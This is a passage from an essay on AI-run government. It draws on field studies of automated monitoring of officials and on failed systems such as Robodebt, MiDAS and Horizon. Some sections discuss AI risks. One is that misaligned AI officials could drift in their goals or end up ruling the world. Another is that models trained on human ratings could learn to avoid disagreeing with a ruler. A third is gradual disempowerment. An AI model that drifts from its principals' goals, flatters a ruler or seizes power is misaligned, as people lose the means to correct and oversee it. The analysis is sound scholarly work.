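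One source of failure, officials' delay in acting on accurate information, would shrink only under full automation. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a program that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings and followed them up late and inconsistently. A system that could cancel registrations itself would have avoided the delay, but it would also have canceled the registration of any real firm it flagged by mistake.

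### Whether states would still need simple records

States simplified society partly because their clerks could not have handled the detail otherwise. Where simplification only saved clerks' time, AI that reads ordinary prose and interprets photographs could make much of it unnecessary. In the Philippines of 1849, it might have told two people with the same name apart by their relatives, trades and villages, so the governor would not have needed to hand out surnames from a catalogue. In France, it could have valued houses for tax from pictures instead of by counting windows, and peasants would have gained nothing by building fewer of them. It could also have read all of Philip II's petitions on the day they arrived.

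Some simplification helps the people in the records, though. Taxpayers can compare their bills only if the state assesses them all by a rule they understand. The English villagers who used parish registers to claim poor relief needed a short, fixed entry they could point to. If an AI system set each household's tax from ten thousand details, its assessment might reflect the household's circumstances much better than a ledger could, but a farmer who thought his bill was too high would have no entry to dispute.

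An administration with more data can also go on ignoring the same things. A satellite image shows more of a forest than a timber ledger does, but a program that manages the forest for timber will still use the image to measure timber. In Tanzania, an AI system that could read every farmer's letter would have helped only if the planners had wanted to change the plan in response.

Friedrich Hayek raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. People act on this knowledge without writing it down, and statistics cannot include it because statisticians have to treat different things as if they were the same. Prices reflect some of it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know why. Other knowledge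 does not exist until somebody acts. For example, a farmer has to plant a new seed to find out whether it suits his field.

Sensors can now record some of what Hayek thought no central authority could know, including where a ship is and whether a machine is running. But his argument is mainly against making every decision in the capital, which an AI administration would not have to do. It could put a system in each district, let it learn by doing the work, and trust it to make decisions because it shares the ruler's goals. It could also leave farmers and merchants to trade at market prices.

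This reply conflicts with the remedy for drift. Resetting the district's system erases what it learned on the job, but leaving it running gives its goals more time to change. Empires that moved their governors every few years faced a similar choice. A short term gave a governor less time to build a private following, but he had to leave soon after learning how the province worked. A state with AI could make the choice separately for each task and save some lessons in files for the next system to read. Hayek's objection would still apply to anything the old system had learned to do but could not write down.

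AI would therefore reduce the legibility problem, at least for the center. It would do less for people who need to understand the state's decisions, and could leave them worse off.

### Overstretch

AI could lower the cost of governing an empire by reducing spending on salaries and inspectors, and perhaps on soldiers. If tax collectors stopped extorting money, the state could raise more from the same peasants, as in Sng's model of Qing China. But it would still need weapons, energy and computers, and its enemies could buy AI too.

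Suppose a state raises 100 units of revenue and spends 30 on administration and 80 on its frontiers, so it is short by 10. If AI cuts the cost of administration to 10, the state has 10 to spare. But suppose its rivals make similar savings and spend them on their armies, raising the cost of defending the frontiers to 95. The state is short again, by 5. A technology that its rivals could not quickly copy would help it more, but only until they caught up. Its ruler might also spend the surplus on a new war. Cheaper administration would have let Philip II, for example, fight longer for his inheritance.

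Finnveden and colleagues avoid most of this problem because the state they describe already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They treat watching people who might threaten the state as its main expense. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and they estimate that these chips provided about as much computing power as a human brain, or more. At that price, having one AI system watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year.

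Finnveden and colleagues add that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost per person would be about $15,000 at the slower rate and about $300 at the faster one. For a country of 100 million people, that is $30 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. A rich state could easily afford the lower figure, but the higher one would strain most governments. They expect AI to make society rich enough to pay for total surveillance, and they doubt that a dominant state would need nearly that much.

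Suppressing resistance might become more expensive even as surveillance became cheaper. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because automation will leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. The regime would also depend on systems it could not punish, and would probably punish human scapegoats for what the systems did. A revolt would not necessarily succeed, because a state that needs no human soldiers can survive a great deal of discontent, but it would have to keep spending resources to contain that discontent.

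The case is therefore weakest on overstretch. AI could save a state that was slightly short of money, but it would not stop a ruler from promising to defend more than he could pay for.

### Alignment for an empire with rivals

All of this assumes that the systems are aligned. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone knows how to ensure this. In 2023 they wrote that humanity knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. But they argue that a stable state would need to solve only a simple version of the alignment problem. Its systems would not have to be smarter than humans, and their goals would only have to be close enough to the state's. The state could also accept slow and expensive systems in return for understanding them thoroughly.

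This works much better for the state they imagine than for an ordinary empire. A dominant state can use slow, expensive systems because it can stop anyone else from using better ones. But if an empire has a neighboring rival that starts running its army with faster systems nobody has examined closely, the empire has to do the same or risk defeat. Testing is also easiest when the testers are at least as capable as the systems they test, and the simplest way for a state to guarantee this is to stop improving its AI. An empire would therefore have to solve the harder version of alignment before it was dominant enough to rely on the easier one.

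Failure would also be worse than with human officials. An emperor might lose a province to a disloyal governor. Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails while AI keeps becoming more capable and more common, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world. A ruler would have to weigh yearly losses from ordinary corruption against a smaller chance of losing everything.

### Whether an AI state would rot

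A government can become too tangled to change even if its officials are loyal. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson asks whether a world government would decay in this way. He starts with software, where programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually in a hurry, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work than the last, until it is easier to write a new program. Hanson thinks legal systems also become more complex and harder to change. Firms grow more slowly as they age, although old ones are no more likely to die than young ones.

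An AI administration would consist of software that applied laws, so it might rot in both ways. Error correction would not help, because a computer copies a tangled program as faithfully as a tidy one. Hanson notes that people can restore some flexibility by simplifying a system's structure, which software engineers call refactoring, as the emperor Justinian did for Roman law. AI programmers might help more than error correction, because an AI state could have them refactor continually. Hanson also asks whether keeping the system simple and dividing it into parts that depend little on one another would be enough.

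A state could also avoid the problem by changing as little as possible. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution afraid of drift could halt technological and social progress, and they are especially confident that a civilization willing to stagnate could last millions of years on Earth. Again, only a state without rivals could do this.

If the state did rot, however, it would have no rivals to replace it. According to Hanson, industries with many firms keep improving, and innovation drops sharply when a few firms dominate. A company with bad software can see that its competitors are doing better and buy their software, but a single world administration could compare itself only with its own past. Hanson does not say whether world government would rot, and data on the lifespans of states cannot settle the question because they do not record how tangled the administrations were.

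### A ruler who hears his own opinions

Farrell, Newman and Wallace claim in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI distorts decisions and makes dictators more dangerous, because it can feed an autocrat's beliefs back to him. For example, a ruler might believe that the north is full of tax cheats and have 100 households inspected each year, 80 in the north and 20 in the south. If 5% of households in each region cheat, his inspectors would find four cheats in the north and one in the south. An AI system trained on these cases would estimate that 80% of cheats are northerners and assign 80 of next year's inspections to the north. The same result would recur every year and appear to confirm the ruler's belief.

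A competent system could avoid this mistake by comparing the share of inspections that find a cheat, which is 5% in each region, instead of the total number of cheats found. It could also inspect some households at random. So AI does not have to reinforce a ruler's opinions, and could show him that he was wrong about the north.

A ruler might not want to hear what an AI system reported, and could retrain it until it agreed with him. Loyalty would be even harder to measure, because counting can't recover opinions that frightened people never expressed. Zhao Gao's courtiers, who called a deer a horse out of fear, would have done the same in a written survey. AI might infer some of these opinions from what people buy or where they go, but the ruler could check the inferences only by asking people who were afraid to answer.

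*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how a ruler could lose control while still approving every decision. It compares AI that selects evidence and drafts orders to the secretaries who drafted replies for Ming emperors, and argues that two common techniques revive the old dangers. Training a model on human ratings of its answers may teach it to avoid disagreement, and software that picks which documents the model sees gives whoever controls the selection the power of a secretary. An official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system, so officials will seldom override it even when they have doubts.

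Full automation would remove this official and his incentive to agree. But the ruler would still depend on which information the systems passed on to him, and nobody would be left who might privately doubt them.

### Loyal officials and bad goals

AI administration addresses the problem of officials who fail the ruler. But it could make it worse when officials serve a ruler's bad cause well, because human officials who disobey sometimes protect people from the government.

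Suppose a good order does 10 units of good and a bad one does 30 units of harm. Human officials carry out 70% of the good orders, because some officials are lazy or corrupt, and 50% of the bad ones, because some refuse. AI officials carry out every order, good or bad.

| Out of ten orders | Human officials | AI officials |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good, one bad | 63 − 15 = 48 | 90 − 30 = 60 |
| Seven good, three bad | 49 − 45 = 4 | 70 − 90 = −20 |

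With these invented figures, AI officials are better than human ones only if more than five in six of the ruler's orders are good. If human officials resisted good and bad orders equally, the AI officials' loyalty would magnify the good and bad effects of those orders in the same proportion.

The Chinese famine supports both sides of the argument. Some provincial officials sold extra grain back to starving villages before Beijing eased its demands, and AI officials that only followed orders might not have done so. But honest AI officials would have reported the true harvest in 1958, and if Fan and colleagues are right that Mao would have acted on it, millions might have lived. Under a ruler who did not care about the famine, AI officials would have collected the full quota.

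*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this point from single orders to the state as a whole. It argues that governments serve human interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight and staff their offices, partly because officials use discretion when they apply the law, and partly because rulers have to fear coups and uprisings. If AI did all this work, a government could ignore its population at much less risk. A coup-proof army counts as a strength in the case for AI administration, but it removes a safeguard for the ruler's subjects. Ma and Rubin's argument that a weak administration makes a ruler's restraint credible supports the same conclusion.

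The danger is different in a country that controls its rulers. Bullock and colleagues fear that AGI could give the state too much power over society, but also that companies and other private groups could use AGI to become more capable than the state and undermine its authority. A government that refused to automate would be more exposed to being undermined in this way. Kolt asks whom an AI agent should serve, since a system that faithfully pursues one person's goals can harm everyone else. In a public administration, the principal might be the minister, the legislature or the citizens, and an official loyal to one of them may have to disobey another.

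Finnveden and colleagues recognize that a stable state with badly chosen values could be a catastrophe. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. Its AI officials would then carry out the law faithfully, and the public could still change it. This would work only if the officials obeyed a vote that the ruler lost. Human soldiers and clerks decide for themselves whether to obey such a vote, and some have refused to help a ruler stay in office. AI officials would do whatever their goals required, so the public would need to control how those goals were written before the ruler had any reason to fear losing.

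## Trials of automatic monitoring of human officials

Governments and charities have used machines to monitor human officials for more than twenty years, and economists have measured the results in several trials. Most of the machines were simple, such as cameras, time clocks and phones. The trials test one part of the case for AI administration, the claim that a ruler who can see more will get truer reports and more work from his officials. They provide only indirect evidence about AI that replaces officials, because people still did the work and usually decided how to act on what the machines recorded.

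### China's air-pollution monitors

By the early 2010s, China's central government wanted local leaders to reduce air pollution, but it got its figures from those leaders' own environmental bureaus. A leader's promotion depended partly on meeting targets, as it had in 1958, when officials announced record harvests. The bureaus could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number, and nobody checked the figures. The public began to doubt them after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing started publishing its own hourly readings, which were usually higher.

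The government then automated its monitoring stations in three waves that ended in November 2014. More than 1,600 stations sent hourly readings straight to the central government and to public websites, and software raised an alert when readings from neighboring stations didn't match.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometers across, rose by 35% as soon as a city automated its monitoring, and that it stayed higher. They studied 654 stations in 123 cities and knew the day each city switched. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one line to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the lines on that day. Seasons and weather change pollution gradually, which affects the slope of the lines,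 but there is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city connects its monitors to a network.

The average gap was about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average reading after automation, which was 99.5. The average station had therefore been reporting about 65 when it should have reported about 100.

This gap measures earlier falsification only if nothing else changed on the same day. The stations kept the same equipment and method for PM10. The official figures alone could not show whether reporting had become more honest or the air dirtier, so the most important evidence came from satellites and US consulates. Satellite estimates of airborne particles, which no city official could alter, showed no jump, and neither did the readings from consulates in five cities. Some cities might have picked a convenient day to switch, but the 84 that waited for the government's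 deadline had an even larger gap, of 57 micrograms. Greenstone and colleagues also checked that new rules requiring more hours of data per day could not have produced the jump.

Officials had mainly falsified readings of PM10, which determined a city's pollution index more than 90% of the time. The central government judged cities by this index. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the index, rose by only 6% after automation, and reported sulfur dioxide did not clearly rise. To see whether the increase in PM10 lasted, Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that automated on January 1, 2013, with others that had not yet done so. Reported PM10 stayed roughly 24–32% higher over the following year.

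The gap varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data to estimate separately, more than 70% had a positive gap, and in 33 it was unlikely to be due to chance. It exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Officials in poorer and more polluted cities falsified more, but the gap had no clear relation to the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption. These are only correlations, and convictions may be a poor measure of corruption. Still, they suggest that officials lied more because their city's figures were bad than because they were unusually corrupt. If so, replacing them would have done little good.

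The false figures had misled residents as well as the central government. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after automation. The government was also publicizing air pollution more at the time, so the more accurate figures may explain only part of the increase.

Automation removed the easy ways of lying, but officials could still interfere with the air that reached a monitor. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of automated monitors with cotton yarn, and a court later jailed several of them. News reports have also described people spraying water in front of monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues think this may have been less common than plain misreporting. They found no bunching of readings just below the official thresholds after automation, so officials were probably not lowering readings only on borderline days. That test would not detect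 a city that lowered every reading by the same amount.

Officials can also game a monitor without tampering with it. The economists Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang found in 2020 that Chinese officials regulated factories just upstream of river monitors much more strictly than factories just downstream, whose waste the monitors could not detect. The readings were accurate but unrepresentative, because officials had concentrated their effort on the stretch of river being measured. A more precise monitor in the same place would not have fixed this, but additional monitors might, especially if officials did not know where they were.

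### Cameras for teachers and clocks for nurses

The Chinese study compares figures before and after a reform. In other trials, researchers assigned the monitoring at random, so the monitored and unmonitored officials should have been similar at the start.

| Officials | Monitoring | Scale and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village teachers in Rajasthan, India | Dated photographs, tied to pay | 57 monitored schools and 56 others, for 30 months from 2003 | Absence of 21%, compared with 42% |
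| Government nurses in Rajasthan | Time clocks, with fines | 49 monitored health centers and 51 others, for about 16 months from 2006 | A large gain that disappeared |
| Agricultural advisers in Paraguay | Phones with GPS | About 200 advisers, from 2014 | 22% more farmers visited in a week |
| Agricultural officers in Telangana, India | Phone calls to farmers | 498 officers, one round of payments in 2018 | 7.8% fewer farmers left unpaid |

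The charity Seva Mandir runs single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays home. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied what happened when the charity gave some teachers cameras. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

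Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Those with cameras earned 500 rupees for up to ten days of work and 50 more for each further day. This rule let researchers separate the effect of money from the effect of being watched. A teacher who has worked four days and has five left in the month cannot get past ten, so he gains nothing by coming in. At the start of the next month, each day he works brings him closer to the bonus again. The camera records his attendance in both cases, so any difference in attendance should come from the money. Duflo and colleagues found that teachers responded strongly to the money, and that this could explain the whole difference between the two groups of schools. The cameras mattered because the charity needed a reliable count of days to pay teachers by the day.

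The monitored teachers were paid for coming to school, whether or not they taught once there. When researchers visited unannounced, the monitored teachers in open schools were as likely to be teaching as the others. After a year, their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. Teaching apparently took little extra effort once a teacher had walked to school. In contrast, the magistrate with a tax bonus could spend more time on taxes only by taking time away from the dikes.

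Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme with government nurses in the same district, and it failed. The nurses had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day, using a locked and password-protected clock (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster 2008, *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*). A nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and after a second such month she would face suspension. But the charity did not employ the nurses, so it sent its records to the government's health administration, which decided which absences to excuse and how much pay to deduct.

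Monitoring raised the nurses' attendance at first. In health centers with one nurse, random visits from May to October 2006 found 59% of monitored nurses at work on the monitored day, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% for both groups.

Recorded absences did not rise as the nurses stopped coming. Instead, the nurses had more "exempt days", when other duties supposedly kept them away, and more trouble with their clocks, some of which appeared to have been thrown at a wall. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more surveys and immunization work in the villages, where nobody could check on them. A nurse could not keep claiming exempt days without her supervisors' complicity, and Banerjee and colleagues concluded that supervisors were either supplying these excuses or accepting ones that the nurses made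 up.

The list of unexcused absences made the scheme look as though it was still working. The random visits exposed the failure because the people making them did not answer to the health administration. The district's chief health officer was already receiving graphs that showed the exempt days increasing, so more information would not have saved the scheme.

The idea had come from the head of the district, but the health officials under him had to deal with the nurses' complaints. They could not easily cancel a rule that required nurses to turn up only half the time, but they could make it ineffective by excusing absences. Villagers put little pressure on them to enforce it. Most had given up on the public health centers, and even in the early months better attendance did not bring in more patients.

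The teachers' scheme most likely lasted because Seva Mandir employed the teachers and applied its own rule. The teachers also had less secure jobs than most of the nurses, but this probably was not decisive. Some of the monitored nurses worked on yearly contracts, and the effect on them had also disappeared by the end, although their attendance held up for longer.

Superiors may have good reason to tolerate absence. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2014), in *Deal with the Devil*, found that staff at monitored health centers in India became less satisfied with their jobs, and the centers had more trouble hiring nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. They describe an implicit deal in which a government with a limited budget keeps staff in rural posts by letting them skip work or treat private patients. Ma and Rubin explain the Qing emperor's tolerance of hidden tax income in much the same way.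 If staff regard free time as part of their compensation, monitoring reduces it, and the government has to offer something else or lose staff.

### What supervisors knew in Paraguay

Supervisors made monitoring more effective in Paraguay, where the government gave GPS phones to some of its agricultural advisers in 2014. The advisers spent most of their time driving to farms, and the phones let their supervisors see where they went and how long they stayed. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) asked supervisors which advisers should get phones first, then assigned the phones at random, so they could measure the effect separately for the advisers the supervisors had picked and for the rest.

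On average, giving an adviser a tracking phone raised the share of farmers visited in the past week by 6 percentage points, although no pay depended on it. Visits did not become shorter, and farmers were more satisfied. The whole gain came from the advisers whom supervisors had picked, for whom the share rose by 15.4 points. For the others, it fell by 3.6 points, which may have been chance or may have happened because some advisers resented being tracked.

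The supervisors evidently knew something about their staff that headquarters did not. Dal Bó and colleagues found that an adviser's sex, cognitive ability and personality explained little of the supervisors' choices about who should get a phone. A ministry that handed out phones by a simple rule would not have used this local knowledge, which was about officials rather than fields.

But the ministry could also learn much of what it needed without relying on supervisors. Dal Bó and colleagues project that giving phones to the 75% of advisers whom supervisors ranked highest would raise visits by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 points if the ministry gave out the same number of phones at random. If the ministry first ran an experiment and used the results to predict which advisers would respond, it could gain 9 points by giving phones to 70% of advisers. Data can therefore sometimes replace the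 judgment of middle managers, but to get those data, the ministry had to include advisers whom the supervisors would have left out.

### Phone calls to farmers

A government can also find out what its officials do by asking the people they are supposed to serve. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana set out to give its farmers about $900 million in paper checks before the monsoon to buy seed and fertilizer. It told about a quarter of the 498 officers in charge of distribution that a call center would phone at least 100 of their farmers. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect from bank records of who had cashed a check.

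In areas without the calls, 83% of farmers eventually got their money. The calls raised that share by 1.3 percentage points, or about 17,800 farmers. This effect was small, but the calls cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. The improvement seems to have come from officers expecting the calls, since they saw the results only after farmers had received nearly 95% of the checks they would ever get.

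The call center could reach only the roughly 60% of farmers who had a listed mobile number, so officers might have neglected the rest. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign of this, possibly because officers could not tell which farmers the center would call, whereas everyone knows where a river monitor stands. Handing out a whole village's checks may also have been easier than picking out the farmers with phones.

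The farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6% of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to decide which officers to push harder, but not to impose serious penalties based on one round of calls. Becker and Stigler's model supports this caution, because an officer who could lose his post through a data error has less to gain from doing his job honestly. Muralidharan and colleagues also expect such calls to improve government only where politicians want it to improve, as Telangana's did.

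### Honest claimants whom the machine turned away

In Jharkhand, another Indian state, the government used machines to check the people who received benefits as well as the dealers who supplied them. Poor households buy subsidized food from local dealers, and a dealer could sell some of the grain elsewhere and record it as delivered. The state started requiring buyers to prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system. Between 2016 and 2018, it also canceled ration cards that it believed were in the names of people who did not exist.

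*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. According to The Wire, a survey for the same research found that close to 88% of the canceled cards had belonged to genuine households.

When fake cards are rare, a high share of cancellations can be wrong even if the state usually identifies people correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cards in 1,000 are fake, and that the state cancels all of these and 15% of the genuine ones. It then cancels 167 cards, of which 147, or 88%, belong to real households. A minister who counted every canceled card as fake would overestimate the number of fakes about eightfold.

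The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors judge the official reform more harshly, summarizing it as "pain without gain". They argue that a short episode of "reconciliation", in which the state reduced dealers' deliveries by the amount of grain that electronic records implied they still held, does not change that judgment. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation. Both sides accept that the reform hurt legitimate beneficiaries, and they disagree mainly about how much it reduced corruption.

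Before the reform, a dealer could give grain to a family he knew even if its papers were wrong, but he could also use that freedom to steal. A machine that rejects every unmatched fingerprint prevents both. A family with worn fingers or a faulty record then has to prove that the machine is wrong, like people who receive automated demands for debts they do not owe. The family knows about the mistake, so the state can find out about it, but only if somebody asks. Calls like Telangana's could find such families, provided the call list still included people whose cards the state had canceled.

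After more than a decade of research on biometric checks in India, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a way to collect benefits when the system is offline. They also advise governments to put better service for beneficiaries ahead of saving money when they use the technology. An official who can override the system could protect honest families, but he could also help his friends, so someone would have to review a sample of his decisions.

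Of these cases, Jharkhand comes closest to AI that makes the decisions, because a failed match could deny a family food even if the dealer knew who they were. The nurses' trial shows why a government might want such a system. If software had docked the nurses' pay directly, their supervisors could not have protected them by accepting excuses. But some of the village visits were probably real, and software that accepted no excuses would have punished a nurse for going out to vaccinate children. To judge the excuses fairly, it would have needed evidence from the villages, perhaps from calls to the mothers. The health officials who undermined the clocks would also have had reason to undermine the software, so someone above them would have had to want it to work.

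## Automated administration in operation

Jharkhand's machines checked only whether a fingerprint matched a record. Other governments have used software to support much larger conclusions, such as that someone owes the state money, has cheated it, or has stolen from it. Four of these systems failed badly enough to bring inquiries, audits and lawsuits, so we know a lot about what went wrong. None of them resembled a modern language model, and three mostly followed fixed rules. But they were used on real people for years, which provides evidence that no test of a newer system can.

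### What the four systems calculated

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used software known as Robodebt to look for benefit recipients who had earned more than they reported. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight. The software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a whole year, and divided it into equal fortnightly amounts. If this average was higher than what a person had reported for a fortnight, the benefits department asked them to explain. If they didn't answer, or their answer didn't satisfy the department, it told them they owed a debt.

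Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The tax office records his income for the year as $26,000, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified rule), he appears to have been overpaid $500 in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, or $6,500 in total. The department also charged a 10% recovery fee, which brings the bill to $7,150, although he owes nothing. The tax record and the division were both correct, but a person's income in a particular fortnight cannot be worked out from a yearly total.

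The department had used the same tax data before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that an officer reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person or the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this step and left recipients to disprove the figure. The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

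Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports, even though unemployment benefits depend on the week. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of the reversals in one group of cases to quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Staff had been involved in these cases, so having a person in the process did not prevent the error.

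MiDAS also decided whether people had meant to cheat. Wage records do not show intent, so the software had no data on this question. It sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to respond as proof of fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and it counted nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the applications with high scores but were not told why the model had picked them. Families were ruined mostly by what the authority did next. It read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove having paid a few hundred euros of the costs might have to return all of it. A separate fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected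 the agency that arranged their childcare.

*The Chancellor Trap* gives the model too much of the blame when it describes this as an algorithm blinding the state to its citizens' innocence. The model selected parents for checks unfairly, but people had adopted the harsh reading of the law and judges had upheld it. With a perfectly fair model, a different set of parents would have faced the same reading.

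Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, calculated how much cash each branch should have. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall. Bugs sometimes created shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015, a branch transferred £8,000 and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. The Post Office treated such shortfalls as evidence of theft or false accounting and prosecuted subpostmasters.

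| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it computed | Fortnightly income, from tax records | Overpayments and fraud | Which claims were risky | Cash a branch should hold |
| The error | Treated average income as actual income | Averaged wages, and took silence for guilt | Scored nationality as a risk; officials then reclaimed whole benefits over small gaps | Bugs created false shortfalls |
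| People harmed | About 433,000 | Up to 49,910 accused, with most findings reversed | Tens of thousands of families | More than 900 convicted, and thousands more who lost money or work |
| Who noticed first | Government lawyers, before launch | Claimants and their advocates | Parents and a lawyer acting for them | Subpostmasters |
| How long officials resisted | About five years | About two years | About five years | Nearly twenty years |
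| What exposed it | Tribunal rulings, a court case and a Royal Commission | Lawsuits, an audit and a review of the files | The ombudsman, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry | The supplier's error logs, in a High Court case |

All these errors were detectable. Payslips showed what Australians had earned in a given fortnight, and employers in Michigan knew which weeks a person had worked. Dutch parents often had most of their receipts. Horizon came closest to an undetectable error because the disputed record was also the main evidence. A subpostmaster could count the cash in the safe but had no second set of accounts to compare with Horizon's. Fujitsu, the supplier, kept logs of known faults that contained the proof, but subpostmasters could not see them until a court ordered their disclosure.

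### How bad MiDAS was

The often-cited claim that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which are a better guide to the error rate.

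The agency re-examined 62,784 findings of fraud that nobody had appealed. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589, the computer had flagged the case for an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. Overall, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

So human involvement roughly halved the error rate, although the comparison is imperfect because the computer may have sent investigators different kinds of cases from those it kept. An error rate of 44% is still very high, and investigators who start from a computer's accusation may be inclined to believe it. Judges who heard appeals in other Michigan unemployment cases in the year to September 2016 reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions. People don't usually appeal decisions they think are right, so the agency's overall error rate was probably lower.

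In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests, but very bad at finding fraud. The same software would have done much less damage if the state had used it only to send polite letters asking about discrepancies.

### Warnings that went nowhere

In December 2014, before Robodebt existed, the Australian government's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior manager had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing that proposal.

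By early 2017 there was a public outcry, and the Ombudsman investigated. A second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April that the system complied with the law. The scheme, which the department had paused, resumed. The commission found that these two had acted corruptly and that the other four people it investigated had not. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

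The department also had warnings from the tribunal that heard benefit disputes, which from 2016 to 2022 made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Kyrou writes that first-level decisions were private, so nobody outside could see a pattern, and that the department did not appeal the ones it lost or tell the tribunal about them in later cases. It went on averaging because some tribunal members still accepted the method. In May 2018, a recommendation against appealing one ruling included the warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The head of the department, who by law had to take account of such decisions, never heard about them.

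This is the pattern of China's famine, on a far smaller scale and with far less at stake. Somebody in the organization had the correct information, and the people between him and the top had reasons not to pass it on. The software hid nothing, but it could issue demands much faster than officers reviewing files one at a time, and it removed the officers who might have looked at a payslip and dropped the case.

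Even a court found it hard to learn what officials had known. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that anyone had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then found new evidence. Eleven years after the Cabinet committee had approved the scheme, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set the earlier settlement aside and approved another A$475 million in compensation, this time covering a claim of misfeasance in public office.

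The other institutions also resisted correction. Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that a state audit in April 2016 found the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Steve Gray, one of the advocates who exposed the false accusations, later became the agency's director, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2017, the Dutch ombudsman criticized the treatment of several hundred families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

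The Post Office defended its Horizon software longest. Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from 2000, and *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009. In 2013, independent accountants the Post Office had hired found faults in the software, and a barrister warned that a Fujitsu witness had failed to tell the courts about known bugs. The Post Office went on defending Horizon in public and later spent heavily fighting 555 subpostmasters in the High Court, which ruled for them in December 2019. English courts had made its position easier by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

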